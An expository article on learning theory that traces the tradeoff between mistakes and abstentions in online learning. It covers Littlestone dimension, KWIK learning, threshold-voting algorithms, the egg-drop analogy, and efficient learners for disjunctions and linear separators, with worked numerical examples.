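# Trading mistakes against abstentions in online learning

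## Two extremes: never abstaining and never being wrong (1988 to 2008)

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that deals with predictions made one at a time. A program, called the learner, receives an input, predicts its label, and then receives the true label before the next input arrives. There is no separate training phase, so the learner has to predict from the first input and improve as it goes. The usual measure of success is the number of wrong predictions over the whole stream.

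Some learners can also abstain, which means answering "I don't know". Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give credit card fraud and medical diagnosis as cases where this option is worth having, because a wrong label has serious consequences and a person can look more closely at whatever the program declines to label. An abstention is less serious than a mistake, but it still creates work for that person, and a learner that abstains on everything is useless even though it makes no mistakes. The main question is therefore how many abstentions it takes to avoid a mistake, and how many abstentions can be saved by allowing a single mistake.

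Research on this tradeoff began with the two extremes. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, found the fewest mistakes that a learner can guarantee if it never abstains. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, counted abstentions for a learner that may never be wrong. Later work studied learners that may abstain and are also allowed a few mistakes.

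### The protocol

Fix a set of possible inputs and two labels, + and −. A hypothesis is a rule that gives every input a label, and the hypothesis class H is the set of rules that the learner considers possible. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, set out each round like this:

1. An adversary picks an input and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner answers +, − or "I don't know".
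3. The adversary reveals the true label, whatever the learner answered.

A wrong prediction of + or − counts as a mistake, but an abstention does not. The mistake budget k is the most mistakes the learner may make over the whole stream. Littlestone's learner has a large enough budget that it never needs to abstain, while the learner of Li and colleagues has k = 0.

Letting an adversary choose the stream means that any guarantee must hold on every stream, with no assumption about where the inputs come from. The adversary must be restricted, because otherwise it could declare every prediction wrong, as Sutherland and Hu (2025) observe in *Online Learning*. The standard restriction, realizability, requires that some hypothesis in H, called the target, label every input in the stream correctly. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can wait to choose the target, as long as at least one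 hypothesis in H always fits all the labels so far. Waiting gives the adversary no extra power, because an adversary that knows how the learner works could have simulated the whole game beforehand.

The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every label the learner has used so far. Zhang and Chaudhuri give a small example with inputs 1 to 4 and four thresholds h₁ to h₄, where hᵢ labels x as + exactly when x ≤ i. If the adversary shows 2 and reveals +, h₁ drops out. The three remaining hypotheses all label 1 and 2 as + but disagree on 3 and 4. Under realizability the target never drops out, so any label that all the remaining hypotheses agree on, such as + for 1 and 2, must be correct.

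A bound on the number of mistakes does not limit when they occur. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one input any number of times before presenting a new one.

### No abstentions: majority vote and mistake trees

A learner that must always predict could pick any surviving hypothesis and follow it until it fails. Each failure removes at least one hypothesis, so this costs up to |H| − 1 mistakes. Majority vote does far better. The learner predicts whichever label most of the version space gives, and removes the hypotheses that turn out wrong. (Littlestone, who calls this the halving algorithm, traces the idea to several earlier authors.)

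Whenever the majority vote is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses in the version space gave the wrong label and are eliminated. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M hypotheses remain. The target is one of them, so 1 ≤ |H|/2^M, which gives M ≤ log₂|H|. With a million hypotheses, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, whereas following an arbitrary surviving hypothesis might lead to 999,999. The bound does not cover computing time, and the learner has to evaluate every surviving hypothesis on every round.

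The number of hypotheses is a crude measure of difficulty, though. Littlestone gave a class of nine hypotheses on eight inputs, a₁ to a₈, for which majority vote can make three mistakes although a better strategy makes at most two. Five of the hypotheses each label a different one of a₁ to a₅ as + and everything else as −. The other four label a₁ to a₅ as − and a₆ as +, and cover the four possible labellings of a₇ and a₈. Suppose the adversary starts with a₆. The majority predicts −, by five to four. If the true label is +, the learner has made one mistake and can be forced into two more, because the four remaining hypotheses allow any labels on a₇ and a₈. If the learner instead predicts + and is wrong, the five remaining hypotheses can cause only one more mistake, because the learner can predict − until the single + appears.

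Mistake trees generalize that reasoning. A mistake tree is a complete binary tree with an input at each internal node and two branches below it, labeled − and +. For every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis in H must give exactly the labels along the path. For the four thresholds, one such tree has 3 at the root, 2 below the root's − branch and 4 below its + branch. The four leaves are then h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and the tree has depth 2.

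Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, call the depth of the deepest such tree Littlestone's dimension, written L here. L is exactly the fewest mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee, and the upper and lower bounds each have a short argument.

No learner can guarantee fewer than L mistakes, because an adversary can use the tree to choose inputs and labels. The adversary shows the input at the root, waits for the prediction, reveals the opposite label, and moves down the branch for that label. It repeats this until it reaches the bottom of the tree. The learner errs at every node on the path, and some hypothesis still fits all the revealed labels.

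Littlestone proved the other half with a different voting rule. His standard optimal algorithm splits the version space by the label each hypothesis gives to the current input, computes the dimension L of each part, and predicts the label of the part with the larger value. Suppose the version space has dimension r and the prediction is wrong. If the remaining part still had dimension r, the other part would too, since the learner chose the larger. Joining a tree of depth r from each part, with the current input at a new root, would then give a tree of depth r + 1, which contradicts the version space having dimension r. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0 the remaining hypotheses agree on every input, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

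For a finite class, the same reasoning gives a recursion. L is 0 when H holds one hypothesis. Otherwise, each input on which the hypotheses disagree splits H into two parts, and L is 1 plus the smaller of the two parts' dimensions, maximized over these inputs. Ben-David and colleagues note that if the adversary follows a random path down the tree, even a randomized learner makes at least L/2 mistakes in expectation.

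Even with an exact formula, computing L for an explicitly listed class is hard in general, and exact values are rare. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, record that a chain of c thresholds has dimension ⌊log₂ c⌋, so binary search is optimal there. They also show that for intervals on m ≥ 3 points, where the learner has to find two endpoints, the dimension lies between 2 log₂(m + 1) − 2.645 and 2 log₂(m + 1) − 1.614. The obvious learner, which waits for a positive example and then runs a binary search for each endpoint, is not always optimal. On seven points an adversary can force it to make five mistakes, while an optimal learner makes at most four.

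### No mistakes: reliable learning and KWIK

In the same year as Littlestone's paper, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied learners that abstain rather than risk a mistake. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* calls a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces answers "Yes" only on positive instances and "No" only on negative ones. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also required the algorithm to be useful, meaning that with high probability the program abstains on only a small fraction of inputs.

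Their learner works offline, studying random examples first and answering questions later. A teacher helps by breaking a complicated concept into simple ones, taught one per lesson. Their running example is who counts as a dependent for US income tax. For each simple concept, the learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples and trusts an answer only when all the candidates agree. In later lessons it discards any example on which the candidates from an earlier lesson disagree, which stops errors from carrying over into later lessons.

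Li and colleagues reached the same principle from reinforcement learning, where a program's actions determine what it observes next. In their example, an agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a small network. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of its known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits weights to what it has observed. Those weights give the top route a cost of 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and never discovers that the top route costs 12. A learner that separated the costs it could derive from those it could not would have marked the top route as unknown and tried it.

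Their model, KWIK (for "knows what it knows"), requires every prediction to be accurate and bounds the number of abstentions. The full definition covers numerical outputs, noise and a small probability of failure; with two labels and no noise, it reduces to the case k = 0. Unlike a learner in the protocol above, a KWIK learner sees the true label only after it abstains. Balsubramani (2015) remarks in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that this makes no difference at k = 0, because a prediction that is certain to be right already gives the label.

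Li and colleagues give the enumeration algorithm for finite classes. On each input, the learner predicts a label if every hypothesis in the version space gives that label. Otherwise it abstains, sees the true label, and removes the hypotheses that were wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis and never the target, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. A learner with no mistake budget has to abstain whenever two remaining hypotheses disagree, because either label could be the true one.

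Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar. One regular patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present unless another, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner wants to predict from the list of people present whether a fight will break out. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups but only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times. Majority vote on the same class makes at most 8 mistakes.

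Whether enumeration needs |H| − 1 abstentions depends on the class. Sayedi and colleagues show that it does if, for any group of two or more hypotheses, some input separates exactly one of them from the rest. The adversary presents that input and gives the label that the larger group predicts, so each abstention removes only one hypothesis. Thresholds satisfy this condition. In the worst case with 1,024 thresholds, a learner that never errs abstains 1,023 times, and a learner that never abstains makes 10 mistakes. If H instead contains every possible labelling of m inputs, the worst case is m abstentions for the first learner and m mistakes for the second. The class has 2^m hypotheses, but a learner that abstains once on each input knows every label after m abstentions, and an adversary can force a mistake on each input if the learner never abstains.

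A learner that makes no mistakes and abstains at most B times can guess instead of abstaining, and then it makes at most B mistakes. L therefore never exceeds the number of abstentions needed at k = 0, but that number can be far larger than L. For conjunctions of p yes-or-no variables, Li and colleagues report p + 1 mistakes without abstentions, but at least on the order of 2^(p/2) abstentions without mistakes.

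### One mistake against a million abstentions

The clearest example of this gap is the class of singletons. The inputs are strings of p bits, and each string has one hypothesis that labels it + and every other string −, so the class has 2^p hypotheses.

A learner that never abstains can predict − every time. It makes one mistake, when the special string appears, and then knows the target. So L = 1, although log₂|H| = p. If k = 0, the adversary can show 2^p − 1 different strings and reveal − for each. The learner has to abstain every time, because any string not yet seen might be the special one. For p = 20, that is 1,048,575 abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues observe that allowing one mistake reduces this to zero.

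This happens because a − label rules out only one hypothesis, while a + label rules out all but one. A learner that guesses − until it sees a + makes its only mistake on the label that identifies the target. Enumeration abstains every time a − rules out a hypothesis. On an infinite set of inputs, the same argument shows that the first learner still makes at most one mistake, while no finite number of abstentions is enough for enumeration. More generally, as *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) notes, the class of functions with at most s positive points has Littlestone dimension s.

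### Shattering, VC dimension and thresholds on [0,1]

The same 2025 paper calls classes with finite Littlestone dimension L "somewhat contrived", since even a very ordinary class can have infinite L. An older measure, the VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class shatters, meaning that its hypotheses produce every possible labelling of the set. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard contrast between the two: finite d is enough for learning when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, while a finite mistake bound against an adversary requires finite L.

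The VC dimension is never larger than L. Given a shattered set of d inputs, we can build a tree with the first input at every node of the first level, the second input at every node of the second level, and so on. Every path fits some hypothesis, so this is a mistake tree of depth d. A finite class H with VC dimension d therefore satisfies d ≤ L ≤ log₂|H|.

Now let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1. For each a in that interval, let h_a label x as + exactly when x ≤ a. The class shatters a single point such as 1/2, since a threshold can fall on either side of it. It shatters no pair x < y, because no threshold labels x as − and y as +, so d = 1.

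Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. Sutherland and Hu prove this with an adversary that always plays the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. It starts with 1/2. If the learner predicts +, the adversary reveals −, which puts the threshold below 1/2, and plays 1/4 next. If the learner then predicts −, the adversary reveals +, and the next input is 3/8. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, and an interval of width 2^(−T) still contains infinitely many thresholds that fit every label. Abstaining does not help when k = 0, because any finite bound on abstentions would give an equal bound on mistakes.

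A learner can make finitely many mistakes on every target even when the dimension is infinite. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) points out that thresholds on the natural numbers have no infinitely deep mistake tree, whereas thresholds on the real line do. On the natural numbers, a learner can predict + until it errs at some x. Fewer than x thresholds then remain, so majority vote makes at most log₂ x further mistakes. The total is finite for every target, but no single bound holds for all targets.

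The trouble on [0,1] arises because the adversary can choose inputs in the gap between the largest input labelled + and the smallest labelled −. Independent random draws rarely land there. For the draw on round t to fall in the gap, it must be the largest + or the smallest − among the first t draws. Since every order of the draws is equally likely, this happens with probability at most 2/t. Over a million rounds, this adds up to fewer than 29 uncertain inputs on average. Enumeration would abstain on those and label all the others correctly.

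## How a few permitted mistakes cut the abstentions (2010)

One mistake can replace a million abstentions for singletons, but only because a single + label identifies the target. In 2010, Sayedi and colleagues asked how much a few mistakes can reduce abstentions for an arbitrary finite class. Their learner knows its mistake budget k in advance and must stay within it on every realizable stream while minimizing the worst-case number of abstentions. At k = 0 this is KWIK, and once k reaches log₂|H|, majority vote needs no abstentions. Between these budgets, the learner changes strategy after each mistake, so unlike a KWIK learner it also has to see the true labels of its predictions.

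### One permitted mistake

Suppose k = 1. For each input, the learner counts how many hypotheses in the version space predict + and how many predict −. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, the learner predicts the majority's label. Otherwise, it abstains. It then sees the true label and removes the hypotheses that were wrong. After its one mistake, it switches to enumeration and abstains whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree.

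With a million hypotheses, the threshold is 1,000. If an input splits them 600,000 to 400,000, the learner abstains, and the true label then eliminates at least 400,000 of them. If a later input has only 700 hypotheses in the minority, the learner predicts the majority's label. If that prediction is wrong, only those 700 remain, and enumeration needs at most 699 abstentions.

The general bound follows from counting the abstentions before and after the mistake. Each abstention before the mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| such abstentions. The mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, so enumeration adds fewer than √|H| abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|, which for a million hypotheses is 2,000 instead of 999,999.

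The learner can risk predicting on a lopsided vote because a mistake there would eliminate nearly every hypothesis, while an abstention might eliminate only one. On a close vote, abstaining is worthwhile because either label removes a large part of the version space. Balsubramani describes the margin of the vote as a measure of the learner's confidence, but a large majority is not evidence of being right here, since the adversary may well have put the target in the minority.

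With a threshold of s, the learner abstains at most |H|/s times before the mistake and fewer than s times after it. The sum of these bounds, |H|/s + s, is smallest at s = √|H|, where the two terms are equal.

Sayedi and colleagues add, without giving the details, that a learner can reduce its abstentions to about √(2|H|) by adjusting the threshold as it goes. With a fixed threshold, a learner that errs on the first input abstains fewer than 1,000 times in all, whereas a late mistake can bring the total close to 2,000. The learner would therefore do better to predict with the majority against larger minorities at the start, and only against smaller ones later.

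Suppose the learner wants to abstain at most b more times and has not yet made its mistake. It can predict with the majority whenever the minority has at most b + 1 members. If that prediction is wrong, only the minority remains, and enumeration on b + 1 hypotheses takes at most b abstentions. Otherwise the learner abstains, which removes at least b + 2 hypotheses and leaves it b − 1 abstentions. When b reaches 0, it can handle three hypotheses, since the minority among three is never more than one. So b abstentions are enough for 3 + (3 + 4 + … + (b + 2)) = (b + 2)(b + 3)/2 hypotheses. This is roughly b²/2, so b is about √(2|H|). For a million hypotheses, b is exactly 1,412.

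### The general algorithm

For larger budgets, Sayedi and colleagues use the same vote with a threshold that the learner resets after each mistake. V denotes the current version space.

1. Start with the threshold s = |H|^(k/(k+1)).
2. On each input, abstain if the minority has s or more members. Otherwise predict the majority's label.
3. Remove the hypotheses that were wrong.
4. After the i-th mistake, reset s to |V|^((k−i)/(k+1−i)).

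The learner makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. The proof is by induction on k. At k = 0 the threshold is 1, so the learner abstains on every disagreement. This is enumeration, which abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

For larger k, assume that the bound holds for a budget of k − 1. Before the first mistake, each abstention removes at least |H|^(k/(k+1)) hypotheses, so there are at most |H| / |H|^(k/(k+1)) = |H|^(1/(k+1)) such abstentions. The first mistake leaves fewer than |H|^(k/(k+1)) hypotheses and a budget of k − 1. By the assumption, the learner then abstains at most k · (|H|^(k/(k+1)))^(1/k) = k|H|^(1/(k+1)) more times. The total is at most (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

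The thresholds thus divide the stream into k + 1 stages with the same limit on abstentions in each. With a million hypotheses and k = 2, the first threshold is 10,000, and the learner abstains at most 100 times before its first mistake. Fewer than 10,000 hypotheses then remain, so the next threshold is at most 100, and the learner again abstains at most 100 times. The second mistake leaves fewer than 100 hypotheses for enumeration, so the learner abstains fewer than 300 times in total.

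The published pseudocode, like Balsubramani's restatement, has the learner abstain only when the minority is strictly larger than s, but the proof works only if the learner also abstains when the minority equals s. After the k-th mistake s equals 1, so under the published rule the learner would predict against a single dissenting hypothesis and could make one mistake too many. Sayedi and colleagues use the correct condition, "s or more", when they describe the rule for k = 1.

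### Eggs, floors and drops

Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to a classic puzzle about dropping eggs from a building. *The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) gives the rules. The aim is to find which floors an egg will break from, using as few drops as possible in the worst case. An egg can be reused, undamaged, until it breaks. An egg that breaks from one floor would also break from every higher floor.

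With one egg, the only safe method is to go up one floor at a time from the first floor. Two eggs allow larger steps. For 36 floors, Boardman drops the first egg from floors 8, 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36 until it breaks, then uses the second egg to test the skipped floors one by one. For example, if the first egg breaks at floor 8, floors 1 to 7 are left to test. No case takes more than eight drops.

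The steps shrink for the same reason that the learner's threshold should shrink. In the lecture slides *Egg Problems*, Gasarch first tries equal steps of ten floors in a 100-storey building. This takes 11 drops if the egg breaks at once but 19 if it breaks at the last step. Shrinking the steps evens out the cases and lowers the worst one to 14. For a building of n floors, equal steps take about 2√n drops and shrinking steps about √(2n), the same figures as for a learner allowed one mistake.

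The puzzle matches the learning problem if each floor stands for a hypothesis that might be the target and each drop stands for a nontrivial round, Zhang and Chaudhuri's term for a round on which the learner abstains or makes a mistake. Suppose someone drops an egg from g floors above the highest floor known to be safe. If the egg survives, that rules out g floors, just as an abstention can rule out a minority of g hypotheses. If it breaks, the answer lies within those g floors and one fewer egg remains, just as a mistake leaves only the minority and reduces the number of mistakes still allowed.

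A budget of k mistakes corresponds to k + 1 eggs because the last egg's break ends the search and does not stand for a mistake. Once k eggs have broken, the searcher has to go up floor by floor with the remaining one, just as a learner with no mistakes left has to abstain on every disagreement.

The puzzle also gives the best thresholds for any budget. Let F(t, j) be the number of floors that t drops and j eggs can handle. After the first drop there are t − 1 drops left, with j eggs if it survived and j − 1 if it broke. Boardman therefore gets

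F(t, j) = F(t−1, j) + F(t−1, j−1) + 1,

where the 1 is the floor of the drop itself. The solution is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(t, 1) + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, j). Boardman explains this by writing 0 for each drop that the egg survives and 1 for each break, and filling up with zeros if the search ends early. Each floor then matches one string of t bits with at least one and at most j ones.

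A learner can follow the same recurrence. Let W(t, k) be the size of the largest version space it can handle within t nontrivial rounds and k mistakes. The learner predicts the majority's label if the minority has at most W(t−1, k−1) members, because it could still finish within the limits after a mistake. Otherwise it abstains and removes at least W(t−1, k−1) + 1 hypotheses. This gives W(t, k) = W(t−1, k) + W(t−1, k−1) + 1, and comparing the starting values shows that W(t, k) = F(t+1, k+1). The learner therefore needs one nontrivial round fewer than the number of drops for |H| floors and k + 1 eggs. At most t − k of its t rounds are abstentions, because it always predicts once its remaining rounds equal its remaining mistakes.

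In 2015 Balsubramani listed as an open problem his suspicion that results on the egg puzzle would tighten the 2010 bound. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved the tighter bound in 2016 by a different method, and remarked that it was already implicit in the 2010 paper. The improvement is a constant factor for each k. Papadopoulos (2026) shows in *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* that whenever there are fewer eggs than drops, the optimal number of drops for n floors and j eggs is within j of (n · j!)^(1/j). In the learner's terms, the exponent 1/(k+1) stays the same, but the factor k + 1 in the 2010 bound becomes roughly the (k+1)-th root of (k+1)!, which is about 3 instead of 6 at k = 5.

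### How much each mistake saves

The table gives the guaranteed maximum number of abstentions for a class of a million hypotheses. The middle column is the bound for the 2010 algorithm, and the last column comes from the egg-drop recurrence.

| Mistake budget k | Threshold reset only after mistakes | Threshold adjusted after every nontrivial round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,412 |
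| 2 | 300 | 179 |
| 3 | about 126 | 67 |
| 4 | about 79 | 38 |
| 5 | 60 | 26 |

According to the middle column, permitting one mistake saves 997,999 abstentions, a second saves another 1,700, a third about 174 and a fourth about 47. If one mistake does as much harm as 100 abstentions, the third is worth permitting but the fourth is not. The last column leads to the same choice.

Permitting one mistake cuts abstentions so much because the learner no longer has to abstain on inputs that separate one hypothesis from the rest. At k = 0, each of those inputs can force an abstention and eliminate only one hypothesis. With one mistake permitted, the learner predicts the majority's label on them instead. If the adversary gives that label, the prediction is correct. If it gives the other label, the learner makes its one mistake, but very few hypotheses remain. To force an abstention, the adversary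 has to choose an input that splits the hypotheses fairly evenly, so either label eliminates many of them.

After the mistake, the adversary can go back to eliminating hypotheses one at a time, but it has fewer than 1,000 left. Allowing a second mistake reduces the abstentions in this stage too. There are far fewer abstentions left to save, and the bound on them falls from the square root of the number of hypotheses to the cube root.

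### What the bound leaves out

The 2010 algorithm has to count the vote of every hypothesis in the version space on every round. A class with one hypothesis for each subset of 50 variables has 2^50 members, about a million billion. With k = 9, the bound for this class is only 320 abstentions, but counting 2^50 votes on every round is impractical, and Sayedi and colleagues call the algorithm inefficient. However, its decisions depend only on the sizes of the two groups, so a learner that can estimate those sizes does not have to list the hypotheses. Sayedi and colleagues used this to build a fast algorithm for linear separators.

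The bound also depends only on the number of hypotheses. It gives no finite guarantee for infinite classes, and it can be far too high for finite ones. For example, the class of all labellings of 20 inputs has 1,048,576 members, so the bound at k = 1 is 2,048 abstentions. But 20 abstentions are enough even without mistakes, and the first mistake saves only one. No class has a worse rate than one abstention saved per extra mistake, because a learner can always use the mistake to guess once where it would have abstained.

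The formula also starts to rise again when the budget is large. For a million hypotheses, it reaches its minimum of about 38 at k = 13 and climbs to 40 at k = 19, although majority vote never abstains with that budget. The egg-drop recurrence correctly gives 0 abstentions at k = 19.

Sometimes the algorithm itself does worse than necessary, as it does on Littlestone's class of nine hypotheses. An optimal learner with a budget of two mistakes never has to abstain on this class. The 2010 algorithm with k = 2 starts with a threshold of 9^(2/3), about 4.3, so on a₆ it follows the majority of five to four, just as majority vote does. If that is a mistake, four hypotheses remain and the new threshold is 2. The four split two against two on a₇, so the learner abstains. It could have avoided this abstention by predicting + on a₆.

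## Fast algorithms for disjunctions and linear separators (2010 to 2013)

Even a simple class can have far too many hypotheses for the 2010 algorithm to count. For example, a program might predict whether a meal will make a patient ill. Each of p yes-or-no variables records whether the meal contains a particular ingredient. Several unknown ingredients trigger a reaction, and their variables are the relevant ones. The label is + (the patient reacts) exactly when at least one relevant variable is on. A rule of this form is called a monotone disjunction.

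Any subset of the ingredients could be the set of triggers, so the class has 2^p hypotheses. With 100 ingredients that is about 1.3 × 10^30, too many to count one by one. Every meal that causes a reaction adds the condition that at least one of its ingredients is a trigger, and nobody knows a fast way to count exactly the subsets that meet many such overlapping conditions.

Sayedi and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that track individual variables. They chose monotone disjunctions partly because the results carry over to other classes. For example, the algorithms can also handle rules such as "egg present or milk absent" if each ingredient is given a second variable that is on when the ingredient is absent.

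A learner that never abstains can start by treating all p ingredients as possible triggers. It predicts + whenever a meal contains a possible trigger, and if the patient does not react, it rules out every ingredient in that meal. It rules out at least one ingredient with each mistake, so it makes at most p mistakes. No learner can guarantee fewer without abstaining, because the adversary can serve each ingredient on its own and reveal the opposite of every prediction.

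This limit of p applies to targets of any size. If only a few variables are relevant, Littlestone's Winnow algorithm can make far fewer mistakes. It gives each variable a weight, predicts + when the total weight of the variables that are on exceeds a threshold, and adjusts those weights after each mistake. *Online Learning and Resource-Bounded Dimension* gives its bound as 2r log p + 2 mistakes when at most r variables are relevant. For p = 100 and r = 2, the bound is 28 mistakes with no abstentions. The algorithms below make no assumption about r.

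### Three pools of variables

The first 2010 algorithm sorts the variables into known triggers, cleared ingredients and unsettled ones. All the variables start out unsettled. On each meal, the learner does the following:

1. If the meal contains a known trigger, predict +. If it contains only cleared ingredients, predict −.
2. Otherwise, count the unsettled ingredients in the meal. If there are two or more, predict +. If there is only one, abstain.
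3. After a mistake, clear all the unsettled ingredients in the meal. After an abstention, use the true label to settle the single ingredient.

Predictions in step 1 are always correct, so a mistake can only happen when the learner predicts + on a meal with at least two unsettled ingredients. The true label is then −, which means that none of them is a trigger, and the mistake settles at least two variables. An abstention settles exactly one, because the other ingredients in the meal are already known to be harmless. There are only p variables to settle, so if the learner makes M mistakes and abstains A times,

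2M + A ≤ p.

The learner therefore makes at most p/2 mistakes, and at most p − 2M abstentions if it makes M mistakes. The adversary controls the balance between the two. With 100 ingredients, it can force 50 mistakes and no abstentions by serving harmless ingredients in pairs, or 100 abstentions and no mistakes by serving every ingredient alone.

M + A is never more than p. Sayedi and colleagues point out that this gives the algorithm a lower worst-case total penalty than any learner that never abstains, as long as the penalty for an abstention is smaller than the penalty for a mistake.

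### Remembering pairs

When a meal contains two unsettled ingredients, the first algorithm predicts + and learns nothing if the patient reacts. The second algorithm abstains, and if the patient reacts, it records that at least one of the two is a trigger. Later mistakes are then more useful, because clearing one ingredient in a pair proves that the other is a trigger.

The learner is certain of + if a meal contains a known trigger or both members of a pair, and certain of − if every ingredient in it is cleared. In all other cases, it predicts + if at least three of the meal's unsettled ingredients are unpaired, or if the meal has at least two unsettled ingredients and at least one of them belongs to a pair. Otherwise it abstains.

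Every mistake now settles at least three ingredients. If the meal contained three unpaired ingredients, the learner clears all of them. If it contained a member of a pair and another unsettled ingredient, the learner clears both and identifies the first one's partner as a trigger. So the learner makes at most p/3 mistakes.

Here is how the learners compare on six ingredients (egg, fish, milk, nuts, soy and wheat) when milk is the only trigger.

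| Meal | Reaction | Never abstains | Three pools | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| egg, fish | no | mistake | mistake | abstains |
| milk, soy | yes | correct | correct | abstains |
| soy, wheat | no | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| milk | yes | correct | abstains | correct |
| nuts | no | mistake | abstains | abstains |
| **Total** | | 3 mistakes | 2 mistakes, 2 abstentions | 1 mistake, 3 abstentions |

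From the second meal, the pair learner infers that milk or soy is a trigger. The third meal is harmless, which rules out soy, so the learner concludes that milk is the trigger and labels the fourth meal with certainty. The three-pool learner has also ruled out soy by then, but it kept no record of the second meal, so it has to abstain on milk.

Sayedi and colleagues state that the pair algorithm abstains at most 3p/2 − 3M times. Their proof assumes that it forms at most p/2 pairs, but it can form more. When an abstention shows that one member of a pair is a trigger, the other member is unsettled again and can join a new pair. If there are three ingredients, all triggers, and the meals are {1, 2}, {1}, {2, 3}, {2} and {3}, the learner abstains on all five, although the stated bound is 4.5. The same pattern with p ingredients forces 2p − 1 abstentions.

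A different count gives a correct bound. Give each unpaired, unsettled ingredient two points and each pair three points, so the learner starts with 2p points. Forming a pair turns four points into three. Confirming one member of a pair as a trigger turns three points into two, because its partner becomes unpaired. Any other abstention uses up at least two points. A mistake uses up at least five, because it involves either three unpaired ingredients or a pair and at least one more ingredient. Therefore, A + 5M ≤ 2p.

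For 100 variables, the guarantees are as follows.

| Learner | Most mistakes | Most abstentions if it makes M mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 100 | 0 |
| Three pools | 50 | 100 − 2M |
| Pairs | 33 | 200 − 5M (published as 150 − 3M) |

The general finite-class bound for the same class is 198 abstentions with a budget of 50 mistakes and 261 with a budget of 33. Both fast algorithms have better guarantees here than the slow one because they use the structure of disjunctions.

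### Replacing abstentions with guesses

Sayedi and colleagues observe that if a learner with at most k mistakes and A abstentions guesses at random instead of abstaining, it makes at most k + A mistakes. An adversary can force p mistakes on any learner that always predicts, so k + A must be at least p for any algorithm. Each mistake removed from the guarantee therefore requires at least one abstention. With p = 100 variables, a learner allowed 50 mistakes needs at least 50 abstentions in the worst case, and one allowed 33 mistakes needs at least 67.

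Random labels give another limit. Suppose the adversary serves each of the p ingredients alone and tosses a coin for each label. A prediction is wrong with probability 1/2, so it adds 1 to 2M + A on average, and an abstention always adds 1. After p meals the average of 2M + A is p whatever the learner does, so on some stream the sum must reach at least p. The three-pool algorithm keeps the sum to at most p on every stream, so no learner can have a better guarantee for it.

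The three-pool algorithm is therefore optimal if an abstention counts exactly half as much as a mistake. If an abstention counts much less, the improvement from using pairs justifies the extra work. When an abstention counts a tenth as much as a mistake, the worst-case total for 100 variables is equivalent to 50 mistakes with three pools and at most 36.5 with pairs.

### Linear separators: voting by volume

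For linear separators, a learner can estimate the vote by sampling, even though the class is infinite.

A linear separator gives each of p input coordinates a weight and labels an input + if the weighted sum is positive. The target separator has weight vector w*, so the label of x is the sign of w*·x. If inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between + and −, an adversary can keep narrowing down the boundary forever, as with thresholds on [0,1]. Sayedi and colleagues rule this out by scaling w* and all inputs to length 1 and assuming a margin γ, which means that w*·x is always at least γ or at most −γ.

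The version space is then a region of possible weight vectors, and its volume replaces the number of hypotheses. The region starts as a cube in which every weight lies between −(1 + γ/√p) and 1 + γ/√p. Each true label removes the weight vectors that would have given the wrong answer.

The margin stops the region from shrinking to nothing. Changing every weight in w* by less than γ/√p moves the vector by a distance of less than γ, which changes w*·x by less than γ and so cannot change any label. A small cube of side 2γ/√p around w* therefore always survives. The ratio of the starting volume to the volume of this small cube is

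R = ((1 + γ/√p) / (γ/√p))^p.

A learner that never abstains can predict the label with the larger share of the volume. Each mistake then at least halves the region, so the learner makes at most log₂ R mistakes. For p = 10 and γ = 0.1, R is about 1.4 × 10^15 and the limit is 50 mistakes.

Now suppose the learner has a budget of k mistakes. Let C = R^(1/k). If one label has at most a 1/C share of the volume, the learner predicts the other label. Otherwise it abstains.

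A mistake leaves at most a 1/C share of the region. After k mistakes the volume has fallen by a factor of at least C^k = R, which is as far as it can fall, so there is no room for another mistake. An abstention removes more than a 1/C share, which multiplies the volume by less than 1 − 1/C. This is at most e^(−1/C), so A abstentions shrink the region by a factor of at least e^(A/C). That factor cannot exceed R, and therefore A ≤ C ln R, or

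A ≤ R^(1/k) ln R.

With p = 10, γ = 0.1 and k = 10, C is about 32.6 and ln R is about 34.9, so the limit is about 1,137 abstentions. Lowering the guarantee from 50 mistakes to 10 therefore takes at most about 28 abstentions for each mistake removed. The limit is about 199 abstentions with k = 20 and about 37,000 with k = 5. Balsubramani summarizes the bound for small margins as roughly (√p/γ)^(p/k), leaving out the logarithmic factor.

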